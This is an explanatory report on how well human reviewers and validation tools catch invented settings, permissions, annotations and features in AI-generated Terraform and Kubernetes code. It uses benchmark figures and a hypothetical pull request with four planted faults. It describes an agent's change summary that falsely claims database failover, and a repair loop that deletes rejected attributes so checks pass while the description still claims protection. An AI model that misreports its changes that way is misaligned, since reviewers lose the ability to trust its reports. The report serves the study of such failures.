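# Can human review of AI-generated infrastructure code catch fabricated interfaces and features?

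## Infrastructure code, fabricated interfaces and the path to approval

Infrastructure code consists of files and scripts that define an organisation's servers, networks, permissions and deployments. Engineers used to set these up by hand in a cloud provider's web console. With infrastructure code, they write down the setup they want and a tool builds it. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues explain in *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) that teams can then treat configuration like any other software, keeping old versions, running automated tests and deploying the same configuration repeatedly. The two tools that matter most here are Terraform and Kubernetes. Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, creates resources at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kubernetes, an open-source system, runs applications across a group of machines and is configured through files called manifests.

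AI systems now write much of this code. They sometimes name a setting that doesn't exist or describe behaviour that the code doesn't produce, and many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch these errors before the change goes live. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving reviewers invented infrastructure settings and counting how many they find. The evidence comes from similar tasks, such as reviewing ordinary program code, and applying it to infrastructure takes some care.

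### What one line can do

A Terraform file consists mostly of blocks, each describing one thing that should exist:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "archive" {
  bucket        = "example-order-archive"
  force_destroy = false
}
```

The first line declares a bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service S3, and gives it the nickname "archive" for use elsewhere in the code. The lines inside the braces are arguments. `bucket` sets the bucket's real name, and `force_destroy` controls what happens to the files if someone later deletes the bucket. The block describes only the end state, and Terraform works out which calls to AWS will produce it.

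Suppose someone changes `false` to `true`. Destroying the bucket will now delete every object in it, including locked ones, and "these objects are not recoverable", according to Pulumi's *Bucket* (2026), the reference page for the same resource in a rival tool whose AWS package wraps Terraform's. The edit itself deletes nothing. The tool stores the new value until a later change removes the bucket, and whoever reviews that change may never see the line that made it dangerous.

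Exposing data takes just as little typing. An `acl` of `public-read` lets anyone on the internet list a bucket's contents, and an access policy with an asterisk in place of an account name can make the files public too, unless a separate setting blocks public access. Terraform cannot change certain arguments on a running database, so editing one of them makes it destroy the database and create an empty replacement. Deleting the database's block from the file also destroys it. Errors in an ordinary program often produce wrong output that the developer can fix by correcting the code and running it again, but errors in infrastructure code affect live systems, usually with an administrator's powers.

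### Names that never existed

A fabricated interface is a resource type, argument, permission, command option or package that appears in the code but has never existed. The closest definition in the research literature concerns ordinary programming libraries. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinations as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". This category is somewhat wider because it also includes wrong data types passed to real functions. The paper distinguishes hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the outside world, from syntax errors, which break the programming language's internal rules.

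A reviewer fluent in Terraform can find a missing brace by reading the file, but must already know, or look up, whether a well-formed argument exists. An invented name is often a real name in the wrong place, which makes it harder to spot. An argument counts as fabricated if the component in question never accepted it, even if a related component does.

A stale interface is a once-valid name that its makers have since renamed or removed. Before version 1.25, Kubernetes let people restrict a container's access to the operating system through an annotation (a named note attached to an object) beginning `seccomp.security.alpha.kubernetes.io`. Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* now marks it "non-functional". A reviewer who learned Kubernetes before that change might recognise the name and approve it.

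Unlike stale names, deprecated names are ones the tool still accepts, though its makers advise against them. HashiCorp announced in *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource* that version 4.0 of the AWS provider, the plug-in through which Terraform connects to AWS, created separate resources for managing S3 buckets. Pulumi still lists twenty arguments on the bucket itself and marks at least a dozen of them deprecated. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, Terraform's rules provide a warning period, and a removed name causes a validation error only after the provider's next major release.

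The same researchers separated stale names from fabricated ones by taking the arguments, blocks and resource types that Terraform had rejected and searching for them in the AWS provider's changelog, from the first version in June 2017 to April 2025. If the changelog recorded a name's deprecation, the name had once been valid; otherwise, as far as the changelog could show, it had never existed. The method depends on the changelog being complete, but it is about the best test available after the fact.

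A fabricated feature is behaviour that the code, its comments or its description claims but the real components do not provide. Every name in the file may still be genuine. One of the test prompts that Nekrasov and colleagues used asked for a "serverless" cluster of MSK, an AWS service for streaming messages. The model produced `aws_msk_cluster`, a real resource that creates an ordinary cluster, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. Choosing the wrong real resource is an ordinary bug. If the model had also written a comment calling the result serverless, the comment would have been a fabricated feature. Other ordinary bugs include a port left open to the wrong network or a missing required setting. Reviewers can find these bugs by thinking hard about what the code does, which is what they train to do.

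### From generation to application

A typical change starts when someone gives a task in plain language to a coding agent, an AI model that can read a team's files, edit them and run commands. The agent edits the infrastructure code and usually writes the summary for reviewers too. So if it invents a setting, it usually also writes the explanation of what that setting does.

Tools then validate the files. Many of these tools rely on a schema, a machine-readable list of the names and value types that a tool or cloud provider accepts. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, Terraform's built-in command checks whether a configuration is syntactically valid and internally consistent. It does not check remote services such as the provider's programming interfaces.

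Next comes the Terraform plan, a preview of what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Producing it requires calls to the cloud provider, as the infrastructure company Spacelift notes, because Terraform has to compare the files with its record of past work and with what is actually running. (Coding agents produce "plans" too. In their case the word means the steps the agent proposes before it acts.)

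The agent, or the engineer directing it, now opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it is merged into the shared code. The reviewer sees the altered lines, the summary, the results of the checks and often the Terraform plan. If the reviewer approves, someone merges the change and a pipeline, an automated series of steps for deploying code, applies it. Terraform calls AWS to create or alter the resources, and Kubernetes manifests go to the cluster. Some teams produce the Terraform plan only after the merge, and some let an agent apply changes to a test environment without a pull request.

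Nekrasov and colleagues classify errors by the stage at which they surface, which gives a fair idea of what each stage can check. Syntax errors break the language's rules. Schema errors conflict with the list of accepted names and types. Runtime errors involve the environment, such as a missing file or an unconfigured provider. Intent errors occur when the code passes all of these checks but the infrastructure is not what the user wanted.

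To check intent, the researchers had a script for each of 458 tasks that specified, in machine-readable form, what the finished infrastructure must contain. They found that 117 of these scripts needed work because they contained errors or required one particular solution when others would have served. A routine change usually has no such script, so the reviewer must judge intent largely by reading the code, which is a weak check. The researchers point out that simple test cases often cannot verify infrastructure code, and that code that looks plausible may fail at deployment because of subtle errors that are hard to find without running it.

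### Three kinds of approval gate

An approval gate is a point where an agent or pipeline stops until a person gives approval. "A human approved it" can refer to very different moments, and the person has different material to judge at each.

The command prompt pauses an agent before it runs a command. The person sees the command, perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and allows or refuses it. `terraform apply` looks the same whether the files behind it are sound or contain an invented argument, so the person has to open the files to answer carefully.

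A person reviews an agent's proposed steps before the agent writes any code. The reviewer reads a short list in prose and can easily redirect the work, for instance by objecting that the agent has picked the wrong database. The list mostly leaves out the names that the code will use. A step such as "turn on deletion protection for the archive bucket" sounds sensible, and the reviewer may approve it without asking whether buckets have such a setting.

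Reviewers approve a merge or deployment after the code is written, when they can see the exact names, the description and the results of the automatic checks together. In some teams, one person approves the merge based on the changed lines and another approves the deployment based on the Terraform plan. The person approving the deployment may be an operations engineer who has never read the code.

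### One change with four faults

A hypothetical online shop keeps old orders in an S3 bucket, runs its website on Kubernetes and stores current orders in a database. An engineer asks a coding agent to protect the archive from deletion, put the website behind a web firewall (a filter for malicious requests) and make the database survive the loss of a data centre. The agent opens a pull request with the following Terraform code. The letters mark the faults and would not appear in a real change.

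```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "archive" {
  bucket              = "example-order-archive"
  deletion_protection = true                       # A
}

resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "no_delete" {
  name = "archive-no-delete"
  role = "shop-app"
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Deny"
      Action   = ["s3:DeleteObjects"]              # B
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::example-order-archive/*"
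    }]
  })
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # engine, size and login settings unchanged
  backup_retention_period = 7
}
```

A Kubernetes manifest in the same pull request sets up the website's public entry point:

```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: shop
  annotations:
    service.beta.kubernetes.io/aws-load-balancer-firewall-enabled: "true"  # C
spec:
  type: LoadBalancer
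  selector:
    app: shop
  ports:
    - port: 443
      targetPort: 8443
```

The description reads: "Protects the order archive against deletion, enables the load balancer's web firewall, and adds automatic failover to a standby for the order database." The failover claim is fault D.

**Fault A** is an invented argument. Pulumi listed twenty bucket arguments in November 2026, and `deletion_protection` is not among them. Kubernetes does, however, give `deletion_protection.enabled=true` as an example of a setting for AWS load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several servers. Buckets do have `force_destroy`, which the agent could have left at false, and `object_lock_enabled`, which turns on S3's mechanism for locking files.

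**Fault B** is an invented action in a permission rule. The rule is supposed to stop the shop's application from deleting archived files, but it denies `s3:DeleteObjects`, which is not an action in AWS's official list, *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*. The list does include an operation called DeleteObjects, which programs call to delete a batch of files. Permission to delete through that call comes from `s3:DeleteObject` (singular) and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, so the rule should have denied those two actions.

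The mistake is easy to make. AWS explains that an action usually controls the operation of the same name, but there are exceptions. ListBuckets requires `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`, and DeleteBucketEncryption, which removes a bucket's encryption settings, requires `s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration`. A person or model that guesses the permission from the operation's name will often be right, but has no pattern to identify the exceptions.

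**Fault C** is an invented annotation. Kubernetes itself does little with most annotations, but controllers, the programs that watch a cluster and carry out its settings, act on specific ones. Kubernetes reserves every name in the `kubernetes.io` namespace and publishes a list of those in use. More than thirty begin with `service.beta.kubernetes.io/aws-load-balancer-`, including `access-log-enabled` and `connection-draining-enabled`. The invented `firewall-enabled` fits this pattern but is not on the list.

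AWS does offer a web firewall for load balancers, but switching it on works differently. An example on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, uses the annotation `alb.ingress.kubernetes.io/wafv2-acl-arn`, which belongs on an Ingress, a separate kind of Kubernetes object for routing web traffic. Its value must identify an existing set of firewall rules, so "true" would not work. Leaving out protection on an Ingress matters because the defaults are open. Kubernetes SIGs' *Ingress annotations* gives the default range of permitted addresses as `0.0.0.0/0`, which is every IPv4 address.

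**Fault D** is a fabricated feature. Every name in the database block is real, and keeping backups for seven days is reasonable, but backups alone don't provide failover. For that, AWS has to maintain a second copy of the database in another location and switch to it when the first one fails. The Terraform setting for failover is `multi_az = true`, which appears in neither the unchanged part of the block nor the new line. A reviewer who suspects faults A, B or C can search for a specific word, but can find fault D only by comparing the description with the code and noticing that a line is missing.

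## How often models invent infrastructure interfaces, and why

Researchers have counted fabrications like Fault A, the invented bucket argument in the shop's pull request, more carefully than other kinds, because Terraform rejects each invented name and logs an error. The most detailed count comes from Nekrasov and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That model is now old, so its error rate is mainly a baseline for judging later ones.

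### What GPT-4o got wrong

The researchers gave GPT-4o 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure and asked for a Terraform configuration for each, with no documentation to consult. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. They then ran Terraform's setup and plan steps on every configuration, using a local program that imitates AWS. Of the 458 configurations, 288 failed this validation. Of the 170 that passed, 124 also matched the user's request.

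The failed configurations produced 774 logged errors. In 326 cases, GPT-4o used an argument where Terraform did not allow it. Another 104 errors were unsupported types of block (a group of settings nested inside a resource), and 44 were resource types that do not exist. Together, these rejected names account for 61% of the errors. Most of the rest were omissions, including 140 missing arguments and 64 missing blocks. Only 12 were errors of syntax or format.

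These figures count individual errors, and a configuration can contain several. The typical failed configuration had two errors, but one had 17, so the 474 rejected names may come from many fewer than 288 files.

The changelog check described earlier identified only 19 of the 474 names as once valid: 17 arguments, two blocks and no resource types. The other 455, or 96%, seemed never to have existed, so outdated knowledge explains little of what Terraform rejected.

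The 96% is probably somewhat too high, though. The researchers counted a name as once valid only if its changelog entry contained the word "deprecated", so they would have counted a name whose entry used other wording as invented. Some of the names are also real but misplaced. The paper's example of a rejected argument is `set_identifier` on a DNS record. That resource does accept the argument, so GPT-4o had probably put it wrongly inside a nested block.

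Outdated knowledge mattered more among the configurations that passed. Of the 42 errors the researchers classified at the intent stage, ten involved an outdated or deprecated resource that Terraform still accepted.

### What newer models get wrong

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) provides the best comparison across model generations. Jouini took 186 tasks from the same family of tests that Nekrasov and colleagues used, updated them for a recent version of the AWS provider, and ran them on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. Without documentation or retries, 59.1% of GPT-4o's configurations passed `terraform validate`, compared with 84.9% of GPT-5.4's. The table shows the outcomes for each set of 186 configurations. The last two rows cover GPT-4o with help, which the next part of this section discusses.

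| Model and help | Failed validation | Failed at the Terraform plan | Failed the intent check | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4, from memory | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools and up to three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 |

Validation failures fell by almost two thirds from one model to the other. This is strong evidence that newer models get more names right, but the failures also include errors other than inventions, such as missing required arguments. Jouini sorted the errors by hand for some of the set-ups, but not for GPT-5.4.

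A second benchmark gives nearly the same pass rate. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had each of seven models write 510 configurations (17 scenarios, six prompt versions and five runs of each). GPT-5.4's configurations passed validation 85.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a Claude Opus model, 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 21.2% and 77.8% for four smaller open models. The scenarios cover only storage buckets, encryption keys and networks, which are among the most common things people build on AWS, so pass rates may be lower for obscure services.

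Models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and Claude mostly failed because their code referred to resources it never defined, such as a log that another resource was supposed to write to. GPT-5.4 also produced loops in which an encryption key and a log each needed the other to exist first. Every argument name in such a configuration can be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of the open models tended to use outdated AWS syntax, and the two weakest models still made errors in Terraform's grammar. Vargas and colleagues describe these patterns but do not count them, so readers cannot tell what share of the failures were inventions.

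Across the seven models, 413 configurations passed validation but then failed at the plan step. In 346 of these, the model had declared a variable for the user to fill in, and the test didn't supply a value. An engineer would have typed one in. GPT-5.4's fairly low pass rate of 73.1% at this step is therefore poor evidence that it invents interfaces or features.

*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) reviews several infrastructure benchmarks and also concludes that syntax is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) is closer to everyday work, because the model has to edit an existing set of files that it can read in full. However, it scores each edit by running tests, and a test can fail because of an invented name or for some other reason. All of these tests predate the models of autumn 2026. Those models may well invent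 fewer names, but nobody appears to have published a count.

### What happens when a model can look names up

A coding agent can search the provider's documentation and read the schema instead of relying on memory, and it can run the validator again after each correction. Both methods remove most of the invented names that Terraform would reject.

Nekrasov and colleagues measured GPT-4o's errors with and without documentation in the prompt. Without it, the model made 502 factual errors, a category that consists mostly of names Terraform does not accept. The number fell to 136 when they added relevant passages found by searching the documentation, and to 61 when they organised the same material as a network of resources and their permitted arguments, built partly from the provider's schema. The researchers later examined ten scripts that still failed under an improved version of the method.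 About 70% of the factual errors in those scripts concerned resources that the search had missed. GPT-4o mostly used the right names when they were in the prompt, and guessed when they were not.

Jouini gave GPT-4o tools to search the documentation, which cut its validation failures from 76 to 27. Letting it see the error messages and retry up to three times reduced them to eight. Only two of the 29 failures that remained after both changes involved an invented property. With documentation and a validator, the older GPT-4o thus did better than GPT-5.4 did without documentation.

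Retrying helps less when the model has not learned the right name. Terraform's error message identifies an unexpected argument but usually doesn't supply the correct one. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, still had 27 invented properties among its 69 failures after documentation searches and retries. With GPT-4o, most tasks succeeded on the first or second attempt, but 16% used every attempt.

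A model can also satisfy the validator without solving the problem. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that sends Terraform's errors back to the model with repair instructions, including one to "drop unsupported/hallucinated" attributes. If an agent followed that instruction in the shop's pull request, it would delete the line `deletion_protection = true`. The error would disappear, but the archive would remain unprotected. If the description still claimed that the change protects the archive, the fabricated interface would have become a fabricated feature, and the file would no longer contain the one word that might have made the reviewer suspicious. The system also instructs the model to preserve the user's intent where possible, which should prevent some of these cases. How often they happen is unknown.

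A technically valid configuration may still not do what the user wanted. In the study by Nekrasov and colleagues, documentation more than doubled the number of valid configurations, but the share of them that did what the user wanted hardly changed. It was 73% without documentation and between 73% and 75% with the various kinds of documentation. In Jouini's test, failures of intent rose from nine to 14 after the retries because more configurations passed the earlier checks and reached the one for intent. The rise overstates the problem, since 11 of the 14 failures disappeared when the prompt included the test's own rules, some of which required labels that the user's request had never mentioned.

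### Invented software packages

Much more data exists on invented packages. Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers install by name from public registries. They matter for infrastructure too, because deployment scripts install them, often on machines with access to passwords and cloud accounts. Researchers can easily check whether a package exists by looking up its name in the registry.

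*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, invented 4.8%, about as many as the commercial models. Leading models no longer reach the worst rates of 2024, but the best rate has barely changed in two years. The two studies extracted package names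 in somewhat different ways, so small differences between their results mean little. Agents that can search the package registry should do better, but Churilov did not test them.

These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an invention. Churilov's November 2026 figures are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of the paper, mainly because the earlier versions counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have different names in the registry and in the code that imports it, and the old method counted some of the import names as inventions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar problem with modules that come with Python. Failing to exclude them raised the measured rate across eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Giving the models retrieved package information cut the correct rate of 24.7%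 to 11.5%.

The same caution applies to a result for the programming language Rust. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* that 22% of the packages named by six models, including GPT-5, did not exist. But in almost half of these cases, the model had treated a real part of a library as a separate package. Several of the names most often counted as invented, such as `tu32` and `ttcplistener`, look like the ordinary Rust types `u32` and `TcpListener` with an extra `t` in front, which the program that extracted the names may have added.

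An attacker can register a package under a name that a model invented, a danger that invented Terraform arguments don't pose. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, recounts that Bar Lanyado noticed models kept recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. If an attacker did the same with malicious code, a reviewer who looked the name up would find it in the registry. Such registrations seem to be uncommon so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

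### Why the invented names look right

A language model writes code a small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. Nothing checks the names it writes against the schema unless a tool does so. Where a resource block needs a setting, the model will write something that looks like one. For a common resource, this is usually a real name that appeared many times in the training data, but for a rarer one it may be an invented name that combines parts of related names.

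Interfaces are easy to invent because cloud providers' names follow patterns. AWS databases have a `deletion_protection` argument and buckets don't, but a model could plausibly infer that they do. As with the permission names behind fault B, a model has to learn the exceptions one by one. In one of Jouini's experiments, GPT-5.4 used the validator's error messages about a smaller model's code to write rules for preventing those errors. One rule was that a message cluster's monitoring settings belong under `open_monitoring`, not `broker_node_group_info`, which a model couldn't work out from a naming pattern.

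Models also invent package names. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to packages by informal names, which models from different companies then learn.

The training data adds another problem, which Nekrasov and colleagues consider a likely cause of their results. Much public Terraform code does not address AWS directly. It uses modules, which are reusable wrappers that a team writes around the real resources, with argument names of the team's choosing:

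```
module "archive" {
  source            = "./company-bucket"
  enable_encryption = true
}
```

The line `enable_encryption = true` is valid if the company's module defines `enable_encryption` and translates it into the real settings. A model that has read many files that use such modules may write the same line inside an ordinary `aws_s3_bucket` block, which has never had that argument. Nobody has traced a particular invention back to such a file, so this explanation is an inference from the kind of code that is publicly available.

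Provider changes can also lead models to write names that no version ever accepted. Before the AWS provider moved bucket settings into separate resources, engineers kept old versions of files by adding a `versioning` block to the bucket. The newer way is to put a `versioning_configuration` block in a separate resource, `aws_s3_bucket_versioning`. Vargas and colleagues found models putting `versioning_configuration` inside the bucket itself. They classify this as outdated syntax, but it combines the new name with the old location, so searching a changelog for names that were once valid would not find it.

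Random variation plays a smaller part than one might expect. GPT-4o made its 774 errors with the temperature at zero. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Getting the same name again is therefore weak evidence that it is real.

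The same study suggests that models sometimes invent names they could have recognised as false. When the researchers asked whether a given package was valid, three of the four models answered correctly more than 75% of the time, even about names from their own output. Asking a model directly may therefore catch some inventions. This is only indirect evidence about infrastructure code, because the models are old and a yes-or-no question about a Python package is easier than recalling which of hundreds of AWS resources accepts a particular argument.

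### Which fabrications are shrinking, and which nobody counts

Invented resource types, blocks and arguments are becoming rarer in Terraform code for AWS. Newer models produce fewer validation failures from memory, and an agent that can search the documentation and rerun the validator removes most of the remaining failures. A reviewer whose team uses such an agent should seldom see an error like fault A. Invented packages have become much rarer in leading open models, but the rate for the best models has stayed near 4%.

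There is much less evidence on the other three faults in the shop's pull request. Fault B, the invented permission `s3:DeleteObjects`, is in a policy that Terraform's schema treats largely as text. Jouini found that tasks involving AWS permissions were the hardest group even with documentation and retries. GPT-4o passed 56% of them, against 84% of all tasks. Jouini attributes this to how hard it is to build the policies and link them to other resources. The scores don't measure how many policies contained an invented permission.

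The Terraform tests do not cover Fault C, which is an annotation in a Kubernetes manifest. They also do not cover Fault D, the false claim about failover, because they score the code a model writes and not how accurately the model describes its change to a reviewer. They therefore provide no rate for fabricated features.

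## Which fabrications the tools reject and which they accept silently

Nekrasov and colleagues classed 94.5% of the errors that Terraform logged for GPT-4o as schema errors. A tool can reject an invented name only if it compares that name with a list of real ones, and much of an infrastructure file is never compared this way. In those parts, the system silently accepts an unknown name, which means it reports no error and the name has no effect. A team that sees the schema check work every day may mistakenly treat a pass as proof that every name in a change is real.

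### What each check compares

Parsing checks whether a file follows the grammar of its language. Terraform files use HashiCorp's configuration language, and Kubernetes manifests use YAML, a format of indented names and values. The parser rejects a missing brace or a badly indented line, but it can accept an invented name, because `deletion_protection = true` is as grammatical as `force_destroy = true`.

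Schema validation compares each name, and the type of its value, with the schema. In Terraform it must catch invented resource types, blocks and arguments. For fault A, the invented bucket argument in the shop's pull request, `terraform validate` would print something like this:

```
Error: Unsupported argument

  on main.tf line 3, in resource "aws_s3_bucket" "archive":
   3:   deletion_protection = true

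An argument named "deletion_protection" is not expected here.
```

The schema comes with whichever version of the AWS provider the team has installed, so a name that the next version removes will pass until the team upgrades. The check also mostly covers only a value's type, so an argument that takes text will accept nearly any text.

The Terraform plan compares the files with the live resources, so it must catch a lookup that finds nothing, such as a block that looks up a network by a name no network has. But a failed plan is weak evidence of fabrication. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the reference solutions from their original benchmark, only 59% completed the plan, because of errors in the solutions and missing packages.

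A successful plan also shows what the code would change. The shop's plan would show the database's backup period changing to seven days and no change to `multi_az`, the failover setting. Someone who knows what failover requires could find fault D, the false failover claim, from this. Terraform reports no error because the code doesn't enable failover.

Applying the code sends requests to AWS or Kubernetes, which enforce their own rules. An invented value can go undetected until this step. For example, Terraform treats the size of a virtual server as text, so a made-up size may pass the plan and fail only when AWS tries to create the server.

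People then compare the running system's behaviour with what they expected. They will notice any fabrication that breaks something in daily use, but they will notice a missing protection only if someone tests for it or the accident it should have prevented happens.

### Unknown actions in AWS permission rules

Fault B, the rule that denies the invented action `s3:DeleteObjects`, passes all the Terraform checks. The `policy` argument takes text, so the function `jsonencode` converts the rule to JSON. Terraform can check that the JSON is well formed, but the provider's schema has no list of AWS actions to check the action against. The plan prints the invented action in full as part of the policy text.

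AWS keeps such rules in a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). According to AWS's *IAM policy validation*, users must fix invalid syntax before they can save a policy in the web console. A separate checker, IAM Access Analyzer, produces findings about the policy's content. It runs automatically in the console if the user has permission to run it, but someone has to request it when using the command line or AWS's programming interface. Terraform works through the programming interface, so a pipeline gets this check only if the team adds it.

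Without Access Analyzer, IAM accepts unknown actions. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM policies* warns people who type action names by hand that "you can create a policy that includes a typo". The console may later show a warning, but the same warning can appear for services still in preview and for real actions that the console doesn't fully support. AWS tells users to ignore it in those cases, which gives them a reason to ignore it when the action doesn't exist.

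AWS itself has published policies that contain nonexistent actions. Its *IAM policy validation check reference* notes that invalid actions "do not affect the permissions granted by the policy".

When AWS accepts a policy that names a nonexistent action, the harm depends on whether the rule allows something or forbids it. AWS's *New Features for IAM Policy Summaries* (2017) gives an example of the milder case, a rule that allows something. A developer writes a policy that allows `s3:ListBuckets`, when the real action is `s3:ListBucket`, and also misspells the name of a database service. AWS saves the policy, but the developer gets "Access denied" messages when testing it and goes looking for the mistake.

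IAM refuses a request unless some rule allows it and no rule denies it. An invented action matches no request that anyone can send, so a rule that allows it grants nothing, and the mistake shows when the application can't do its work. A rule that denies an invented action gives no such signal, because it blocks nothing and the application can still do everything that the other rules permit.

Suppose another policy lets the shop's application read, write and delete files:

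| | Allowed (*A*) | Denied (*D*) | What the application can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | read, write, delete | delete | read, write |
| Rule with fault B | read, write, delete | an action that doesn't exist | read, write, delete |

The application works normally in both rows, and so would any test of its ordinary functions. To find the fault by testing, someone has to try to delete a file and expect a refusal. AWS recommends its policy simulator, which shows how a policy would treat a chosen request, but someone still has to think of choosing deletion. (If no other policy allowed deletion, the default refusal would protect the archive and the faulty rule would be harmless.)

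Fault B is easy to catch. Access Analyzer reports a nonexistent action as an error and, for some common mistakes, suggests the right name. AWS also offers a validator for Terraform that teams can run in a pipeline before deployment. Neither tool can check whether a real action is the right one. If the agent had denied `s3:DeleteObjectTagging`, a real action that removes labels from files, the name would have passed but the files would still have been unprotected.

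### Unknown fields and annotations in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has a stricter check for fields, the named settings in a manifest, but its behavior depends on an option with three values. According to Kubernetes, `strict` rejects a request that contains an unknown field, `warn` accepts the request and returns a warning, and `ignore` turns off the server's check. Under `ignore`, Kubernetes drops the unknown field "silently", according to the help text reproduced by Cake, a build automation tool.

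The Kubernetes field `replicas` sets how many copies of an application should run. Kubernetes (2023) gives the example of someone writing `replica: 1000`, without the final "s". If Kubernetes ignores the misspelled line, it can fall back to the default of one copy, and a busy service may go down.

The setting depends on which program sends the manifest. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, defaults to `strict`, while controllers default to `warn`. Kubernetes' *KEP-2885* (2021), the design document for this check, made strictness optional so that existing programs would keep working. A team that deploys through another program may get only a warning in a log, which the person approving the pull request is unlikely to see.

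People can also turn the check off, sometimes for good reason. An official Kubernetes example runs kubectl with `--validate=false` on a deliberately incomplete file. If an agent copied that option into a deployment script, the script would no longer reject unknown fields in any manifest it sent. The reviewer would have to notice the option, because a manifest with an invented field would look the same as one that had passed the check.

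Even the strict setting only compares field names with the schema. The design document excludes "business-logic" validation, so the check doesn't test whether the settings make sense together. Organisations can also add their own object types to Kubernetes, with their own schemas. If a schema permits unknown fields, the check won't reject them.

Fault C, the invented annotation that is supposed to switch on a web firewall, passes under all three settings. In the Kubernetes schema, `annotations` is one field that holds any number of names, each with a text value. The field check doesn't compare the invented name with anything, because the name is part of the field's content. Kubernetes would refuse the manifest if the quotation marks around `"true"` were missing, because the value would then not be text.

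This openness is useful because it lets separate programs attach information to an object without changes to Kubernetes. The controller that creates the shop's load balancer acts on the annotations its code handles and ignores the rest. So AWS sets up the load balancer and customers can reach the website, but there is no firewall in front of it. An engineer could discover this by checking the load balancer's firewall rules in AWS or by sending a harmless simulated attack, but an ordinary deployment includes neither step.

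A team could compare annotations with the list Kubernetes publishes. But other software makers define annotations too, so a name missing from that list isn't necessarily invented. A useful check would need the documentation for every controller in the cluster, in the version the cluster runs.

### Helm values and text inside arguments

Many teams generate their manifests with Helm, a packaging tool for Kubernetes. A Helm package, called a chart, contains manifest templates and a file of default values. A template might take the number of copies from a value called `replicaCount`. Someone who uses the chart supplies a short list of values, and Helm inserts them in the right places:

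```
replicaCount: 3
firewallEnabled: true
```

If no template uses `firewallEnabled`, the line has no effect on the manifests that Helm produces. Kubernetes never receives the invented name, so even its strict setting can't catch it. An agent can easily make this mistake, because each chart defines its own value names and a name that works in one chart may have no effect in another.

A Helm chart can include a schema for its values, but the schema is optional, and someone has to keep it up to date. GitLab's *Validations of values using JSON Schema* instructs developers to update the schema whenever they add or modify a value in one of the company's charts.

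Having a schema isn't enough to catch invented names, either. Helm uses a format called JSON Schema, which by default permits names that the schema doesn't mention. A simple schema might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "replicaCount": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without the `additionalProperties` line, Helm would reject `replicaCount: abc`, because "abc" isn't a whole number, but would accept `firewallEnabled: true`. With the line, it rejects both. So a reviewer who hears that a chart has a schema also needs to know whether the schema forbids extra names.

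Terraform has the same weakness wherever an argument takes free text or lets users choose the names. The following hypothetical block contains two examples:

```
resource "aws_instance" "worker" {
  # image and size settings unchanged
  tags = {
    DailyBackup = "true"
  }
  user_data = <<-EOT
    #!/bin/bash
    report-tool start --encrypt-all
  EOT
}
```

`tags` attaches labels of the user's choice to a virtual server. The `DailyBackup` label produces a backup only if the organisation runs a program that looks for it. `user_data` holds a script that the server runs when it first starts. If `report-tool` has no `--encrypt-all` option, the command will probably fail then and leave an error in a log on the server. Terraform will already have reported success, because it only creates the server and passes on the script.

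Terraform ignores comments, so a comment can describe any behaviour, even one the code doesn't have, without causing an error. The same is true of the pull request's description, which the deployment tools don't read.

### Checking names without running the code

Static analysis, which includes schema validation, examines code without running it. It can detect invalid names more easily in Terraform than in Python, because Terraform's schema lists every argument that a resource accepts. A Python checker often has to determine what kind of object a variable holds before checking whether a name is valid.

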